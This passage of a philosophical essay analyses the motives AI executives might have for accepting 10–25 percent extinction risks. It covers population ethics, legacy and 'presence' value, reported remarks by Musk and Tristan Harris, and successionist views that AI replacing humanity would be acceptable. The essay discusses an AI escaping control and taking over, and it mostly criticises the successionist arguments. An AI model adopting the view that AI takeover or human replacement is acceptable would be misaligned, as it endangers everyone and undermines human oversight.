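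The impersonal view also has serious problems. If both the quality and the number of lives matter, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living may be better than a smaller, very happy one. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He looked for a principle that would avoid it and also solve the non-identity problem, but admitted that he hadn't found one. The non-identity problem is a good reason to reject the strictest version of step 1, but someone can reject that version without counting each possible future person as much as a living one.

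Miserable lives are a problem for step 2. Most people think it would be wrong to conceive a child certain to live in agony, but that a couple who could have a happy child have no duty to do so. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the asymmetry. If never existing can't be worse for the happy child, it is hard to see how it could be better for the miserable one.

Counting future misery but ignoring future happiness has an alarming consequence: every further generation becomes a reason to favor extinction. Any long future will contain some miserable lives, which extinction would prevent, and the loss of happy lives would not count against it. Some philosophers reply that happy lives can cancel out miserable ones without giving anyone a reason to create more people. This reply avoids the consequence only if the happiness of future people affects how bad extinction is.

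### What living people want from later ones

Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that, in some respects, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. His objection starts from what living people care about, so even someone who accepts the first two steps has to answer it. He asks readers to imagine living a normal lifespan, knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He also considers P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile but nobody dies early. Scheffler thinks people in either situation would lose interest in much of what they do. Work on a cancer treatment that is decades away would seem pointless, and political reform or writing a novel might too.

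An AI catastrophe that killed everyone at once would leave nobody to find life pointless. The objection applies only if it matters that people don't get what they wanted, even when they never find out. Parfit discusses the painter J. M. W. Turner, who wanted his pictures kept together in a gallery of their own. Parfit finds it implausible that we are harming Turner by keeping them apart more than a century after his death. But he thinks it could have been rational for Turner to give up some of his own happiness to get the gallery. An executive can likewise care whether humanity continues, even if he would never notice any loss from its end.

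Even modest concern for humanity's survival after one's own death lowers the break-even risk a lot. Suppose that the rest of someone's life is worth 1 to them, that successful AI would make it worth 2, and that humanity's survival after their death is worth a further k. Their break-even risk is then 1/(2 + k), which is 50 percent if k is 0, 25 percent if k is 2 and 10 percent if k is 8. If Scheffler is right that people care more about humanity's survival than about their own, k is above 1 and the break-even risk is below a third. The break-even risk would be higher if successful AI made lives much longer.

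Bostrom expects people's concern for one another to come to "roughly a wash". A grandmother who would gain from an early launch may prefer to wait for the sake of her grandchildren, but young people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents and grandparents. This is plausible as a point about timing. Häggström objects that it covers only people alive today, so the analysis leaves out his own concern for future generations. The wishes also don't cancel out when the danger is extinction, which would kill the grandmother and the grandchildren and prevent any great-grandchildren. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that some people have preferences about possible future generations.

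Such preferences seem to be common. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of small online samples in the United States and China. Between 66 and 70 percent of participants said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, and between 21 and 27 percent said it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. Yet when Americans ranked eight issues for society, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Most people seem to care about future generations, but less than they care about many problems facing people alive today.

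### Priority for the living

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, prioritizes people alive today without claiming that later people don't matter. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he argues that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, given that experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in twenty. He is therefore very reluctant to accept great harm to people alive today, such as deaths that better medicine could have prevented, for the sake of distant benefits.

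This defense rests on doubt that we can predict the future rather than indifference to it. One reader replied that some long-term effects are easier to predict than others. An observer five million years ago could not have foreseen much about the future of chimpanzees, but might have guessed that the arrival of humans would reduce their numbers. The effect of extinction is even easier to predict, because if no people are left next year, there will be none in a million years. Barnett's better point is that a delay does nothing for the distant future if it only postpones the same outcome. He adds that AI systems might carry on civilization without us, an argument that belongs with successionism.

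He accepts fairly moderate trade-offs. He would clearly delay AI by a year to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would not delay it by a decade to lower the risk by one point, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. Counting only people now alive gives similar answers. At today's death rate, about 620 million people would die in a decade, while lowering the risk of extinction by one point would save an expected 82 million.

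By the same count, though, someone who faces a 25 percent risk should wait a decade if research would bring it below about 19 percent. Barnett thinks the chance that AI directly causes human extinction is very low and that delay would not meaningfully reduce it, so he is not an example of someone who accepts a 10 percent risk. An executive who shares his values but thinks the risk is 25 percent would have much more reason to wait.

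### How little the future has to count

Low concern for future generations does not by itself justify any risk. It only weakens an objection to the risk for someone who already wants abundance or longer life, and how low the concern must be depends on how long the future would be. Suppose that success gives living people 1,400 years instead of 40, that all years count equally, and that later generations would do just as well without that success. If the 40 years are worth 1, the 1,400 years are worth 35. If F is the value of everyone who comes later, the break-even risk is 34/(35 + F). A 25 percent risk is then acceptable if F is no more than about 100, and a 10 percent risk if F is no more than about 300. With a constant population, an F of 100 amounts to 4,000 more years of humanity.

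Parfit's billion years would make F 25 million. To accept a 25 percent risk, the executive would have to give a year of a later person's life less than 1/250,000 of the weight of a year of a living person's. Ordinary favoritism toward one's own generation is much weaker than that. He would need either a steady discount rate, which would also reduce the value of his 1,400 years, or something very close to the person-affecting view.

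An executive can justify the gamble much more easily if he doubts that humanity has a long future. If causes other than AI carry a 1 in 4,000 chance of extinction every year, or about 2.5 percent a century, humanity can expect only 4,000 more years. Aaronson guesses that the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century is far more than 2 percent, which would be enough to justify the gamble if the danger never fell. The executive may care about posterity as much as Parfit did. He accepts the gamble because he expects humanity to die out fairly soon without it, and he would have to refuse if he came to think that people could make the world safer by other means.

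## Personal legacy and the wish to be there

An executive who cares little about future generations still needs a reason to accept the risk. Two possible reasons apply mainly to him as the builder. Legacy value is how much he values bringing about superintelligence himself and being remembered for it. Presence value is how much he values being alive to see it arrive, whether or not it goes well.

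A person can want a legacy without wanting to be there when advanced AI arrives, and vice versa. Someone who wants a legacy has to be the one who builds the AI, but he would still get the credit if he died before the launch. If he only wants to be there, he has to live long enough to see it, but he doesn't mind which company builds the AI.

The wish for a legacy and the wish to be there both differ from the desire for profit. Someone who wants only a legacy would build superintelligence without pay but would want credit for it, which someone who wants only money would not need. Both wishes also differ from the belief that one would build AI more safely than rivals, since that belief could lead even someone who hates attention to start an AI company.

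People often mix these motives. 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) is a Chinese translation of an interview Musk gave his biographer, Walter Isaacson, in October 2026. Musk said that no individual can stop AI, and that taking part is more meaningful than watching and might let him steer the technology. Only the remark about meaning expresses a value of the kind considered here, while the others concern what he thinks his participation would change.

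### Fame needs an audience

The wish to be remembered should make a builder careful, since extinction would leave nobody to remember him. The risk he can accept depends on L, the value of his legacy on the earlier scale, where the status quo is 1 and catastrophe is 0. If success would add only this legacy to the status quo, his break-even risk is L/(1 + L) if a catastrophe would destroy the legacy, and L if it wouldn't.

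To accept a 25 percent risk, he needs an L of 0.33 if extinction would destroy his legacy and 0.25 if it wouldn't. For a 10 percent risk, he needs 0.11 or 0.10. So whether his legacy would survive makes little difference at the risks AI leaders have stated. It matters much more if he values his legacy as highly as everything a catastrophe would destroy, which is an L of 1. He can then accept a risk of up to 50 percent if extinction would destroy his legacy, and any risk at all if it wouldn't.

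The wish for fame gives an executive a better reason to wait. Suppose he cares only about his legacy, and waiting would lower the risk of catastrophe from 25 to 10 percent. By the earlier test, he should wait if his chance of still getting the credit afterwards is above 83 percent. A healthy executive in his forties has only about a 3 percent chance of dying within ten years, so waiting a decade passes the test if nobody is likely to take his place.

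The argument for caution fails if a builder thinks his achievement counts even when nobody survives to admire it. A climber who reaches a summit alone and dies on the way down has still climbed the mountain. Like Turner with his gallery, a builder can also care about something he will never see. But a superintelligence that kills everyone has failed at whatever its makers wanted it to do, and engineers don't usually take pride in a bridge that collapsed. He would have to value having made something so powerful, regardless of what it did next.

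He may also expect the AI to remember him. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who campaigns for limits on AI, described this possibility in a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). He imagined the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek taking some pride that the "digital God" that replaced humanity was his and spoke Chinese instead of English. For this to count as fame, the AI would have to last, keep records of its makers and think well of them. It would probably know who built it, but that knowledge alone would not amount to admiration. A successionist might also value the AI's survival for its own sake, which is a different motive.

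Finally, someone else may get the credit if he waits. Even without a rival company, his own board could replace him and let his successor launch the system. If he cares only about his legacy and has an even chance of still being in charge after the wait, he should launch now at any risk below 50 percent, even if waiting would remove the danger. Job insecurity could therefore make an ambitious executive much more reckless than ambition alone would.

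### Achilles and everyone else

In Homer's *Iliad*, Achilles says he has two possible fates. If he stays to fight at Troy, he will die young and his fame will last forever. If he goes home, he will live a long life and be forgotten. He stays, at least as much out of grief for a dead friend as for glory. In the *Odyssey*, his ghost tells Odysseus that he would rather be a poor man's farmhand than king of all the dead.

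Achilles staked his own life for fame, and the Greeks who sang about him survived. An AI builder would also be risking the lives of the people who would remember him. Even so, if he shares Achilles's priorities and cares about nobody else, he can accept a very large risk. Someone who would give up the rest of his life for fame must value the fame at least as much as that life. Success would give him both, so it is worth at least twice as much to him as the status quo, and his break-even risk is at least 50 percent, even though extinction would wipe out his fame.

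The result changes once other people matter to him. Measure everything in units of the rest of his own life. Let f be the worth of his fame and W the total worth he places on everyone else's lives, and suppose again that success leaves the world otherwise unchanged. His break-even risk is

$$p^*=\frac{f}{1+f+W}$$

or f/(1 + W) if he thinks he would keep the credit after extinction. The table gives the highest W at which he can accept each risk.

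| Worth of his fame | What happens to it in extinction | Highest W for a 10% risk | Highest W for a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the rest of his life | Lost | 8 | 2 |
| Equal to the rest of his life | Kept | 9 | 3 |
| 100 times the rest of his life | Lost | 899 | 299 |
| 100 times the rest of his life | Kept | 999 | 399 |

A father who loves his two children as much as himself has a W of 2 before counting anyone else. Even a man who values his fame a hundred times as much as his own life can accept a 25 percent risk only if more than eight billion other people together matter to him at most 299 times as much as he does to himself, or 399 times if he would keep the credit even after a catastrophe. These values are coherent, but they give other people's lives almost no weight, which is a much more serious objection than the lack of an audience.

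A builder could reply that he isn't trading other people's lives for his glory, because success would benefit them too. That may be true, but then his justification for the risk is the benefit to others. If he gives each other person even a thousandth of the weight he gives himself, W is about eight million, and a legacy worth 100 of his own lives raises his break-even risk by about a thousandth of a percentage point.

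Hume is more sympathetic to ambition. In his essay on the dignity or meanness of human nature, he argues that loving the fame of good actions comes close to loving the actions themselves. Plenty of scientists have done useful work to win glory. A builder who wants people's gratitude has a reason to make his system safe, and he might work harder at it than someone with purer motives. But this defends ambition only as a reason to build well, and doesn't show that his glory can make up for a 25 percent chance of killing those people.

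Some people don't care what they are remembered for. Ancient writers report that in 356 BC a man named Herostratus burned down the Temple of Artemis at Ephesus so that people would remember him. The Ephesians executed him and banned any mention of his name, but the historian Theopompus recorded it anyway.

Even Herostratus needed survivors to remember him, so a builder like him would want to avoid extinction. He would have no such reason to avoid a permanent dictatorship, which might honor him for making it possible. In the earlier illustration, Amodei's 25 percent consists of 11 points of mass death and 14 points of ruined futures that people survive. On those numbers, a builder who wants people to remember him fondly has a 75 percent chance of getting his wish, while one who doesn't mind if they curse him has at least an 89 percent chance. There is no evidence that any AI executive thinks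 this way, and wanting fame would rule it out only for someone who cares about being remembered well.

### Being alive to see it

Someone who wants to witness superintelligence gets his wish whether the outcome is good or bad, as long as a bad outcome leaves him time to notice. If success would change nothing else, his break-even risk equals the value he places on being there. Making the system safer doesn't increase that value, so wanting to be there gives him no reason to spend money on safety. Any such reason has to come from caring about his own life or other people's.

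Presence value could justify a 10 percent risk only if merely seeing superintelligence arrive were worth about five times as much as all the answers for which Aaronson might accept a 2 percent risk.

Presence value also gives a middle-aged executive a reason to want superintelligence built within his lifetime. A 50-year pause would probably mean he never sees it, however much good the pause did for everyone else.

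He has less reason to want it soon. If seeing superintelligence might kill him, he would do better to see it when he is old and has fewer years to lose. Suppose that a successful launch wouldn't change how long he lives, that seeing it is worth v years of life to him, that the risk is p, and that he has a probability m of dying from other causes in the next year. Waiting a year costs him mv, because he might die before the launch. It gains him p years, because he gets to live that year without a chance p of losing it to AI. He should launch only when

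$$mv > p$$

At a 20 percent risk, someone who values the sight at ten years of life should wait until his yearly chance of dying passes 2 percent. An average American man reaches that point in his late sixties. At 55, his chance of dying within a year is about 0.8 percent, so launching at once makes sense only if the sight is worth more than 25 years of his life. If safety research is lowering the risk, he should wait even longer. This calculation ignores everyone else, most of whom are younger than 55 and have more years to lose.

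### What Musk has said about being there

The clearest first-hand evidence for presence value comes from Musk. When he introduced xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, he wondered aloud whether superhuman AI would be bad or good for humanity and said it would most likely be good. He added that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports both remarks.

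Musk had been saying this for two years. At a technology conference in France in June 2023, he said he would still want to be alive to see an AI apocalypse (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). A year later, at the Cannes Lions advertising festival, he said he would "probably" want to be around even if "we're going to be annihilated" (LBBOnline). At the same event, he called the present "the most interesting time in all of history" and told an audience member to enjoy the ride (Business Insider, 2024, *Elon Musk seems to have a rosier outlook on AI right now*).

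These remarks are public, consistent and in his own words, so they are good evidence that Musk places some value on being there. They are much weaker evidence that he builds AI for that reason. He was saying that if AI does go badly, he would rather see it than miss it. An astronomer might feel the same about an asteroid strike and still do everything possible to deflect the asteroid. The value of being there would justify the risk for Musk only if he preferred seeing a dangerous superintelligence to living in a world where nobody builds one. At the 2023 conference, he also called for strong regulation and said "we need to minimize the probability that something will go wrong".

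Musk came closer to discussing that choice in a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, which IT之家's *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险，AI最有可能带来全民富足* (2026) describes. He said he sometimes thinks people shouldn't press a stop button for AI even if one existed, because the most likely outcome is unprecedented abundance for everyone. When the interviewer asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 percent chance of exploding, he said he would, but he then assumed that nothing could be done about the danger. He appealed to abundance when he imagined being able to stop AI, so the wish to be there looks more like a consolation than a reason to accept the risk.

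A remark Musk made in June 2025 hints at something closer to legacy value. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes him as saying that people can be spectators or participants and that he would rather be a participant. But he had just said that AI was "happening whether I do it or not", so he might feel differently if AI would not be developed without him.

### What Tristan Harris reports

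The evidence for legacy value is mostly second-hand, and much of it comes from Harris. In the 2025 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, he described a co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies considering a 20 percent chance that everybody dies and an 80 percent chance of utopia. The co-founder supposedly said he would "clearly accelerate and go for the utopia". Harris didn't name him, and it's unclear from his wording whether he heard this from the co-founder directly.

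The podcast's host, Steven Bartlett, replied that a friend had told him almost exactly the same thing about the founder of "maybe the biggest AI company in the world". This makes the story somewhat more credible, though both men may have heard about the same conversation. Even if the story is accurate, it is evidence that the co-founder would accept a 20 percent risk, but little evidence that he cared about legacy. He wanted utopia, and to accept that risk he needed only to value it at least 1.25 times as much as the status quo. A desire for abundance or longer life could explain why he valued it that much.

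Harris also passed on the impressions of a friend who had interviewed many senior people at AI companies. The friend thought that, fundamentally, they had an emotional desire to meet the most intelligent entity they had ever encountered. He said they found it "thrilling to start an exciting fire" and, because they expected to die either way, preferred to light it and see what happened. This describes presence value well, but it is a secondhand summary of many private conversations, so nobody can tell from it how many of the builders felt this way. Expecting to die anyway would also raise their break-even risk, even if they had no curiosity.

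In April 2026 Harris made a stronger claim on Sam Harris's podcast *Making Sense* (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026). He said that some builders have subconsciously accepted the end of the world and their own deaths, provided that they get to be the one who built the AI that replaces humanity. For such a person, he said, "the end of the world has your logo on it", though he admitted that he didn't know who would be left to read the history book.

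Harris thinks this makes AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. Each side in a nuclear standoff knows that the other would also lose everything in a war, which gives both a reason to trust an agreement. If a builder sees some glory in causing the catastrophe, his rivals can't count on him to avoid it. That would be an important obstacle to any treaty, but only if such builders exist. Harris offered the claim as his own reading of their psychology and didn't say that any of them had confirmed it. A claim about what people have subconsciously accepted is also very hard to disprove.

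Harris's retelling of Musk's remark is another reason for caution. In the 2026 conversation, he paraphrased Musk as preferring "to have built it and have my god be the thing that took over". Musk's remarks in 2023, 2024 and 2025 were about being alive to see what happened, but Harris turned them into a wish for credit. In the earlier interview, Bartlett asked whether Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, cares about humanity, and Harris answered that these leaders all do on some level. If they do, they would find it hard to justify a 10 percent risk for the sake of their own glory.

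Harris's account also depends on builders believing that AI is inevitable. He argues that builders who believe this can tell themselves they aren't to blame for a catastrophe that would have happened anyway. An executive who knew that nobody else would build AI would lose that excuse, and his legacy alone would have to be worth the risk.

If Anyone Builds It treats Musk's remarks as part of the explanation for his conduct, but doubts that such motives are the main reason most AI companies take the risk. It offers other explanations, including that people in the field have grown used to discussing enormous risks and that some have never vividly imagined everyone they know dying. If the second explanation is right, it also weakens the evidence for presence value, because it is easy to say you would like to see the end of the world if you have never really pictured it.

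## The Page–Musk exchange and the acceptance of replacement by AI

Someone who has vividly imagined the end of humanity might still not mind it much if AI carried on. Successionists think this way, so they can accept more risk than people who want the same benefits from AI but think extinction would leave nothing of value.

Musk attributes the best-known expression of this view to Larry Page, who was running Google when it bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014.

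### What Musk says Page told him

Musk began testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI on 28 April 2026. He told the jury that he had once asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk called that insane. Page then called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who gives a being's interests more or less weight because of its species. The fullest quotation is in Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). Two reports of the first day, Roytburg's and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026), include the insult but not the remark about extinction.

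The physicist Max Tegmark heard the argument between Page and Musk himself and described it in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Walter Isaacson tells the story in his biography of Musk, which TIME excerpted as *The control key* (2023). *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation, also recounts it. Musk told it again in December 2026 on a Tablet magazine podcast, which 虎嗅网 published in Chinese.

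| Account | When they argued | What Page said about replacement | Who was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 2017 | A summer night | Digital life is the desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and the outcome will almost certainly be good | Tegmark himself |
| Isaacson, 2023 | Musk's birthday party in 2013 | Machines surpassing humans would be the next stage of evolution | Musk, whom Isaacson interviewed |
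| Metz and colleagues, 2023 | Musk's birthday party in July 2015 | Humans will merge with machines, and the best of many competing intelligences will win | Two guests whom the reporters interviewed |
| Musk's testimony, 2026 | 2015 | Human extinction would be fine if AI survived | Musk |
| Musk's podcast interview, 2026 | His birthday party in Napa Valley | Musk was a speciesist for insisting that humans should still exist | Musk, who says many friends were there |

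There is little doubt about the insult, because Tegmark published it seven years before Musk sued OpenAI and had no stake in the case. The date of the argument is less certain. Isaacson's date is before Google bought DeepMind, while the newspaper's is a few months before OpenAI was founded. Musk says the insult was the last straw that led him to start OpenAI, which fits 2015 better. He also says he often stayed at Page's house and discussed AI with him dozens or hundreds of times, so they may well have had much the same argument at two parties.

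The remark about extinction has much weaker support, because among these accounts it appears only in Musk's testimony. Isaacson's account comes closest. In it, Page asks why consciousness in a machine would not be "just as valuable". But someone can think a machine's consciousness is as valuable as a human's without thinking it fine for the machine to kill the human. Page expected things to go well in Tegmark's account, and expected people to merge with machines in the newspaper's. Musk may have remembered something the others didn't hear, or he may have reduced years of argument to its most damning form. He had a reason to simplify it that way, since the story presents him as the man who founded OpenAI to protect humanity. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, the company's lawyer suggested that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody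 else was in charge.

The friendship may also have ended over a more ordinary dispute about hiring. Musk testified that Page refused ever to speak to him again after Musk hired the researcher Ilya Sutskever away from Google, and Fortune (2023) also describes the hiring as the real break.

None of these accounts comes from Page. The same Fortune article quotes him at a TED event saying of Musk, "He wants to go to Mars, to back up humanity", and calling that a worthy goal. This suggests that Page cares whether humanity survives, although he may just have been polite about a friend.

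Page is a poor example of someone who accepts a 10 to 25 percent risk because, if Tegmark reports him correctly, he thought a good outcome was almost certain.

### Indifference, worthy successors and open preference

Successionists disagree about how good the AI has to be and about whether they actually want it to take over.

The mildest attitude is indifference to which minds survive. Someone who holds it would be sorry to see the universe empty but would not care whether humans or equally rich artificial minds filled it. Page, as Isaacson describes him, sounds like this, and so does Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Verdon has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

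Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organizes symposiums on the subject, wants humanity to build a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and good that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". The Center for Genetics and Society reproduces this definition from a report on one of his events. Faggella compares humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness and asks whether something else might carry it farther. An AI that filled the galaxy with paperclips would not meet his condition for a successor. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a guest in Faggella's interview series, proposed a gentler alternative in *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, since such a civilization could still include people.

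Other successionists welcome replacement. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in the 1980s that our genes had "finally outsmarted themselves" by producing machines that would take over from us, and he looked forward to a world in which these "children of our minds" flourish. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* discusses his view alongside that of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by reward. Sutton says succession to AI is inevitable and we should not resist it, even though AI might "displace us from existence".

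Sutton's remarks suggest different attitudes. *Can Humanity Survive AI* describes a 2015 talk in which he asked his audience to suppose that everything fails and AI kills us all, and then asked whether it is so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life. He was offering consolation for a failure, which is closer to indifference about replacement than to a preference for it. His claim that succession is inevitable is a belief about the future, not a value. If nobody else were going to build AI, the claim would be false and would give him no reason to build it.

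The philosopher Émile Torres argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that many technologists who reject successionism still want to replace our species, only with transformed versions of themselves who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. Both groups do seem to want a world without ordinary humans. But their attitudes to risk should differ a great deal, because a person who hopes to become a digital being loses that hope if an AI kills him first.

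### The argument that replacement need not be a loss

Successionists usually reason in something like this way.

1. What makes the world valuable is what minds experience and achieve, such as happiness, understanding and love.
2. The species of a mind, or the material it runs on, does not matter in itself.
3. AI could have these valuable experiences and achievements, and could have far more of them than humans, because there could be many more AI minds and they could live longer and travel to other stars.
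4. A future with AI and no humans could therefore contain at least as much value as one with humans.
5. So replacement by AI need not be a loss.

Anyone who thinks that a kind, intelligent alien would matter morally already accepts most of the first two steps. The fourth step follows if the third is true, but it is only a claim that such a future is possible, not that it is likely.

The fifth step also requires a successionist to believe that what matters about people can be replaced by an equal amount of the same thing elsewhere, which few parents believe about their own children. The step needs this belief because a total can rise while something precious disappears. If a fire destroyed every painting in the Louvre and artists then filled the building with better ones, visitors might be better off, but the old paintings would still be a loss.

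Successionism needs an impersonal view, so it also conflicts with the person-affecting justification for the risk. A person-affecting view counts only people who already exist, so it excludes future AI minds as well as future humans. An executive who dismisses the loss of later generations because nobody is there to miss them can't consistently count trillions of AI minds, who don't exist yet either, as compensation.

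Successionism could greatly increase the risk that someone who takes the impersonal view could accept. In the earlier example, where later generations hold 99 of the 100 units of value and success adds only two units in total, the break-even risk was about 2 percent. If an AI civilization would preserve some of the value after a catastrophe, the person could accept a 10 percent risk if it preserved at least 82 of the 100 units. A 25 percent risk would require at least 94, which is a lot to expect of an AI that has just escaped human control. This is why Barnett's suggestion that AI systems might carry on civilization without us matters.

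### What acceptance does to the break-even risk

Let k be the value a person places on the aftermath of a catastrophe, as a share of the value of the status quo path. The status quo is still worth 1 and success is worth S. Building AI is then coherent if

$$(1-p)S + pk > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad S > \frac{1-pk}{1-p}$$

At a 25 percent risk, the condition becomes S > (1 − 0.25k)/0.75. S must be above 1.33 for someone who thinks a catastrophe would leave nothing of value (k = 0), but only above 1.17 for someone who thinks it would leave half the value of the present (k = 0.5).

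| Value left after a catastrophe (k) | S needed for a 10% risk | S needed for a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.08 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.17 |
| 0.75 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The gain that success must bring is proportional to the value that a catastrophe would destroy. If k is 1, any improvement justifies any risk. If k is above 1, the person would rather have AI replace humanity than have things go on as they are. With a k of 1.5 and a 25 percent risk, they would build AI even if success left the world nearly a sixth worse than it is now.

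Whether someone accepts replacement by AI matters mostly if they expect little from success. An executive who sets S at 1.5 can accept a 25 percent risk whatever he thinks of AI successors, but one who sets S at 1.1 can accept it only if k is at least 0.7.

But k covers everything that people might mean by catastrophe, and much of it has nothing to do with a thriving AI civilization.

### Catastrophes without a worthy successor

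An engineered disease could kill everyone and leave no AI behind, because today's AI depends on people to keep power stations and chip factories going and would stop soon after they died. A nuclear war that AI helped to start might end the same way. A permanent dictatorship would leave people alive and miserable, which no successionist has any reason to welcome. Amodei's 25 percent could include all of these outcomes, so they lower the average value, for a successionist, of what a catastrophe leaves.

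The AI would also have to be conscious, or create beings who are. Nobody knows whether AI systems can be conscious, and a system that talks convincingly about its feelings may have learned to do so from human writing. If AI systems can't be conscious, replacement could produce a technologically advanced civilization with nobody there to enjoy it, which Bostrom compared to a Disneyland without children.

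Suppose that 60 percent of the catastrophes a person has in mind would leave a lasting AI civilization, that such a civilization would have an even chance of being conscious, and that a conscious one would on average be half as good as ours. Then k is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.15, and accepting a 25 percent risk requires an S of 1.28, only slightly below the 1.33 required of someone who sees no value in replacement. The three figures are invented, but a person has to be confident on all three points for k to be near 1.

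Even "half as good" may be too generous. An AI that takes over is one its makers failed to control. It would succeed because it was good at gaining power, and nobody would have selected it for wisdom or a capacity for joy. Most takeovers would therefore fail Faggella's standard for a worthy successor, because the future would go to whatever system happened to escape first. Someone who sincerely holds his view should be nearly as worried about losing control as anyone else, and should want much more time to find out what a worthy successor would be like.

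In a 2018 essay, Christiano asked when an unaligned AI would be a good successor to humanity. He separated two questions that successionists often merge: whether the AI itself matters morally, as a conscious being would, and whether it has good values. A happy, conscious AI might devote the galaxy to something worthless, and an AI with no feelings might fill it with flourishing people. He thought the second question was more important, and he doubted that being conscious was enough to make an AI a good successor.

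Christiano took the idea seriously, though. He suggested that we might have reason to trust an AI that came out of a process like our own evolution, partly because of reciprocity. If other civilizations face the same choice, each may do better when all are willing to hand over control to minds like themselves. Even if this is right, it supports handing over control to an AI that people have chosen with great care, and is almost no reason to worry less about an AI that takes over because a company misjudged a 25 percent risk.

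### Very large hopes for AI minds

A successionist might answer that k = 0.15 is far too low, since an AI civilization could spread across the galaxy and be worth 1,000 times as much as the status quo. In this version of Pascal's wager, even a small chance of that outcome would make k much larger than 1, and any risk would then be acceptable.

However, success could lead to the same kind of civilization, and with much better odds that it would be a good one. Suppose a good AI civilization is worth 1,000, and that the chance of getting one is 90 percent if people keep control long enough to choose it and 15 percent if an AI escapes. Success is then worth 900 and catastrophe 150. Compared with never building AI, building it is coherent at any risk. But building now at a 25 percent risk is worth

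$$0.75 \times 900 + 0.25 \times 150 = 712.5$$

and waiting until the risk is 10 percent is worth 825 if the delay costs nothing. The person should wait unless the delay would destroy about 14 percent of the value of the whole future. For a civilization that may last billions of years, a delay of a few decades destroys practically none of it. So the more a successionist hopes for from AI minds, the less excuse he has for hurrying.

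The exception is someone who doesn't care which AI takes over, because he thinks they would all be equally good. He gains nothing from making AI safer. But it's hard to see how anyone could know this about systems that don't exist yet.

### Killing people to make room

The reasoning so far depends on adding up value, but many people think killing is wrong for reasons that can't be expressed as a sum. A landlord who murders a family so that he can let the house to a happier one has still wronged the family he killed. An AI catastrophe would likewise wrong eight billion people, even if the AI then lived very happily. Whether those people had agreed to the risk is a separate question.

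Sutton answers by comparing AI systems to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes an essay in which he asks whether a parent would want a button that turned a child off for doing the wrong thing. He also said he doesn't think there is "anything sacred about human DNA". The comparison has some force against people who want to control AI forever, even if it turns out to be conscious and wise. But parents who accept that their children will outlive them don't usually accept that the children may kill them. Nor would a responsible couple have a child who carried a 25 percent chance of killing everyone on Earth. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, responded that what Page and Sutton want amounts to "playing dice".

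AI could replace humanity without violence. People might decide over several centuries to have fewer children and leave more and more to AI, until the last humans died of old age. A person could find this acceptable and still regard a takeover in the next decade as mass murder. Someone's approval of succession in general is therefore not evidence that they would accept the risks AI leaders have stated, unless they say which of the two they mean.

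### Speciesism and loyalty to humans

Page's insult comes from the debate about animals. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous a few years later by comparing speciesism with racism and sexism. Singer argued that giving less weight to a pig's suffering because it is a pig is the same kind of mistake as giving less weight to a person's suffering because of their race, since pain is just as bad whoever feels it. If he is right, the same should be true of any AI that can suffer.

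Bernard Williams replied in an essay, *The Human Prejudice*, published after his death in 2003. He agreed that human beings aren't especially important to the universe, but he thought nothing else was either, because the universe has no point of view. When people judge what is valuable, they do so as humans, with human concerns. Caring especially about other humans is like loyalty, and it doesn't require any theory that humans are superior.

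Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who come to Earth, study us fairly and conclude that the world would go better without us. He thought humans who resisted them would not be making a moral mistake, and that the question to ask anyone who sided with the aliens would be whose side they were on. Musk said on the Tablet podcast that he had asked Page almost exactly the same question.

One objection is that racists can appeal to loyalty too. Williams answered that they rarely do so openly. When asked for a reason, they tend to make up false claims about the other group's intelligence or character. By contrast, people accept "she's a human being" as a reason without further explanation. This is a fair description of how people argue, but it doesn't show that they are right to argue that way. Even if everyone in a society accepted "he's one of our race" as a sufficient reason, racism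 would still be wrong.

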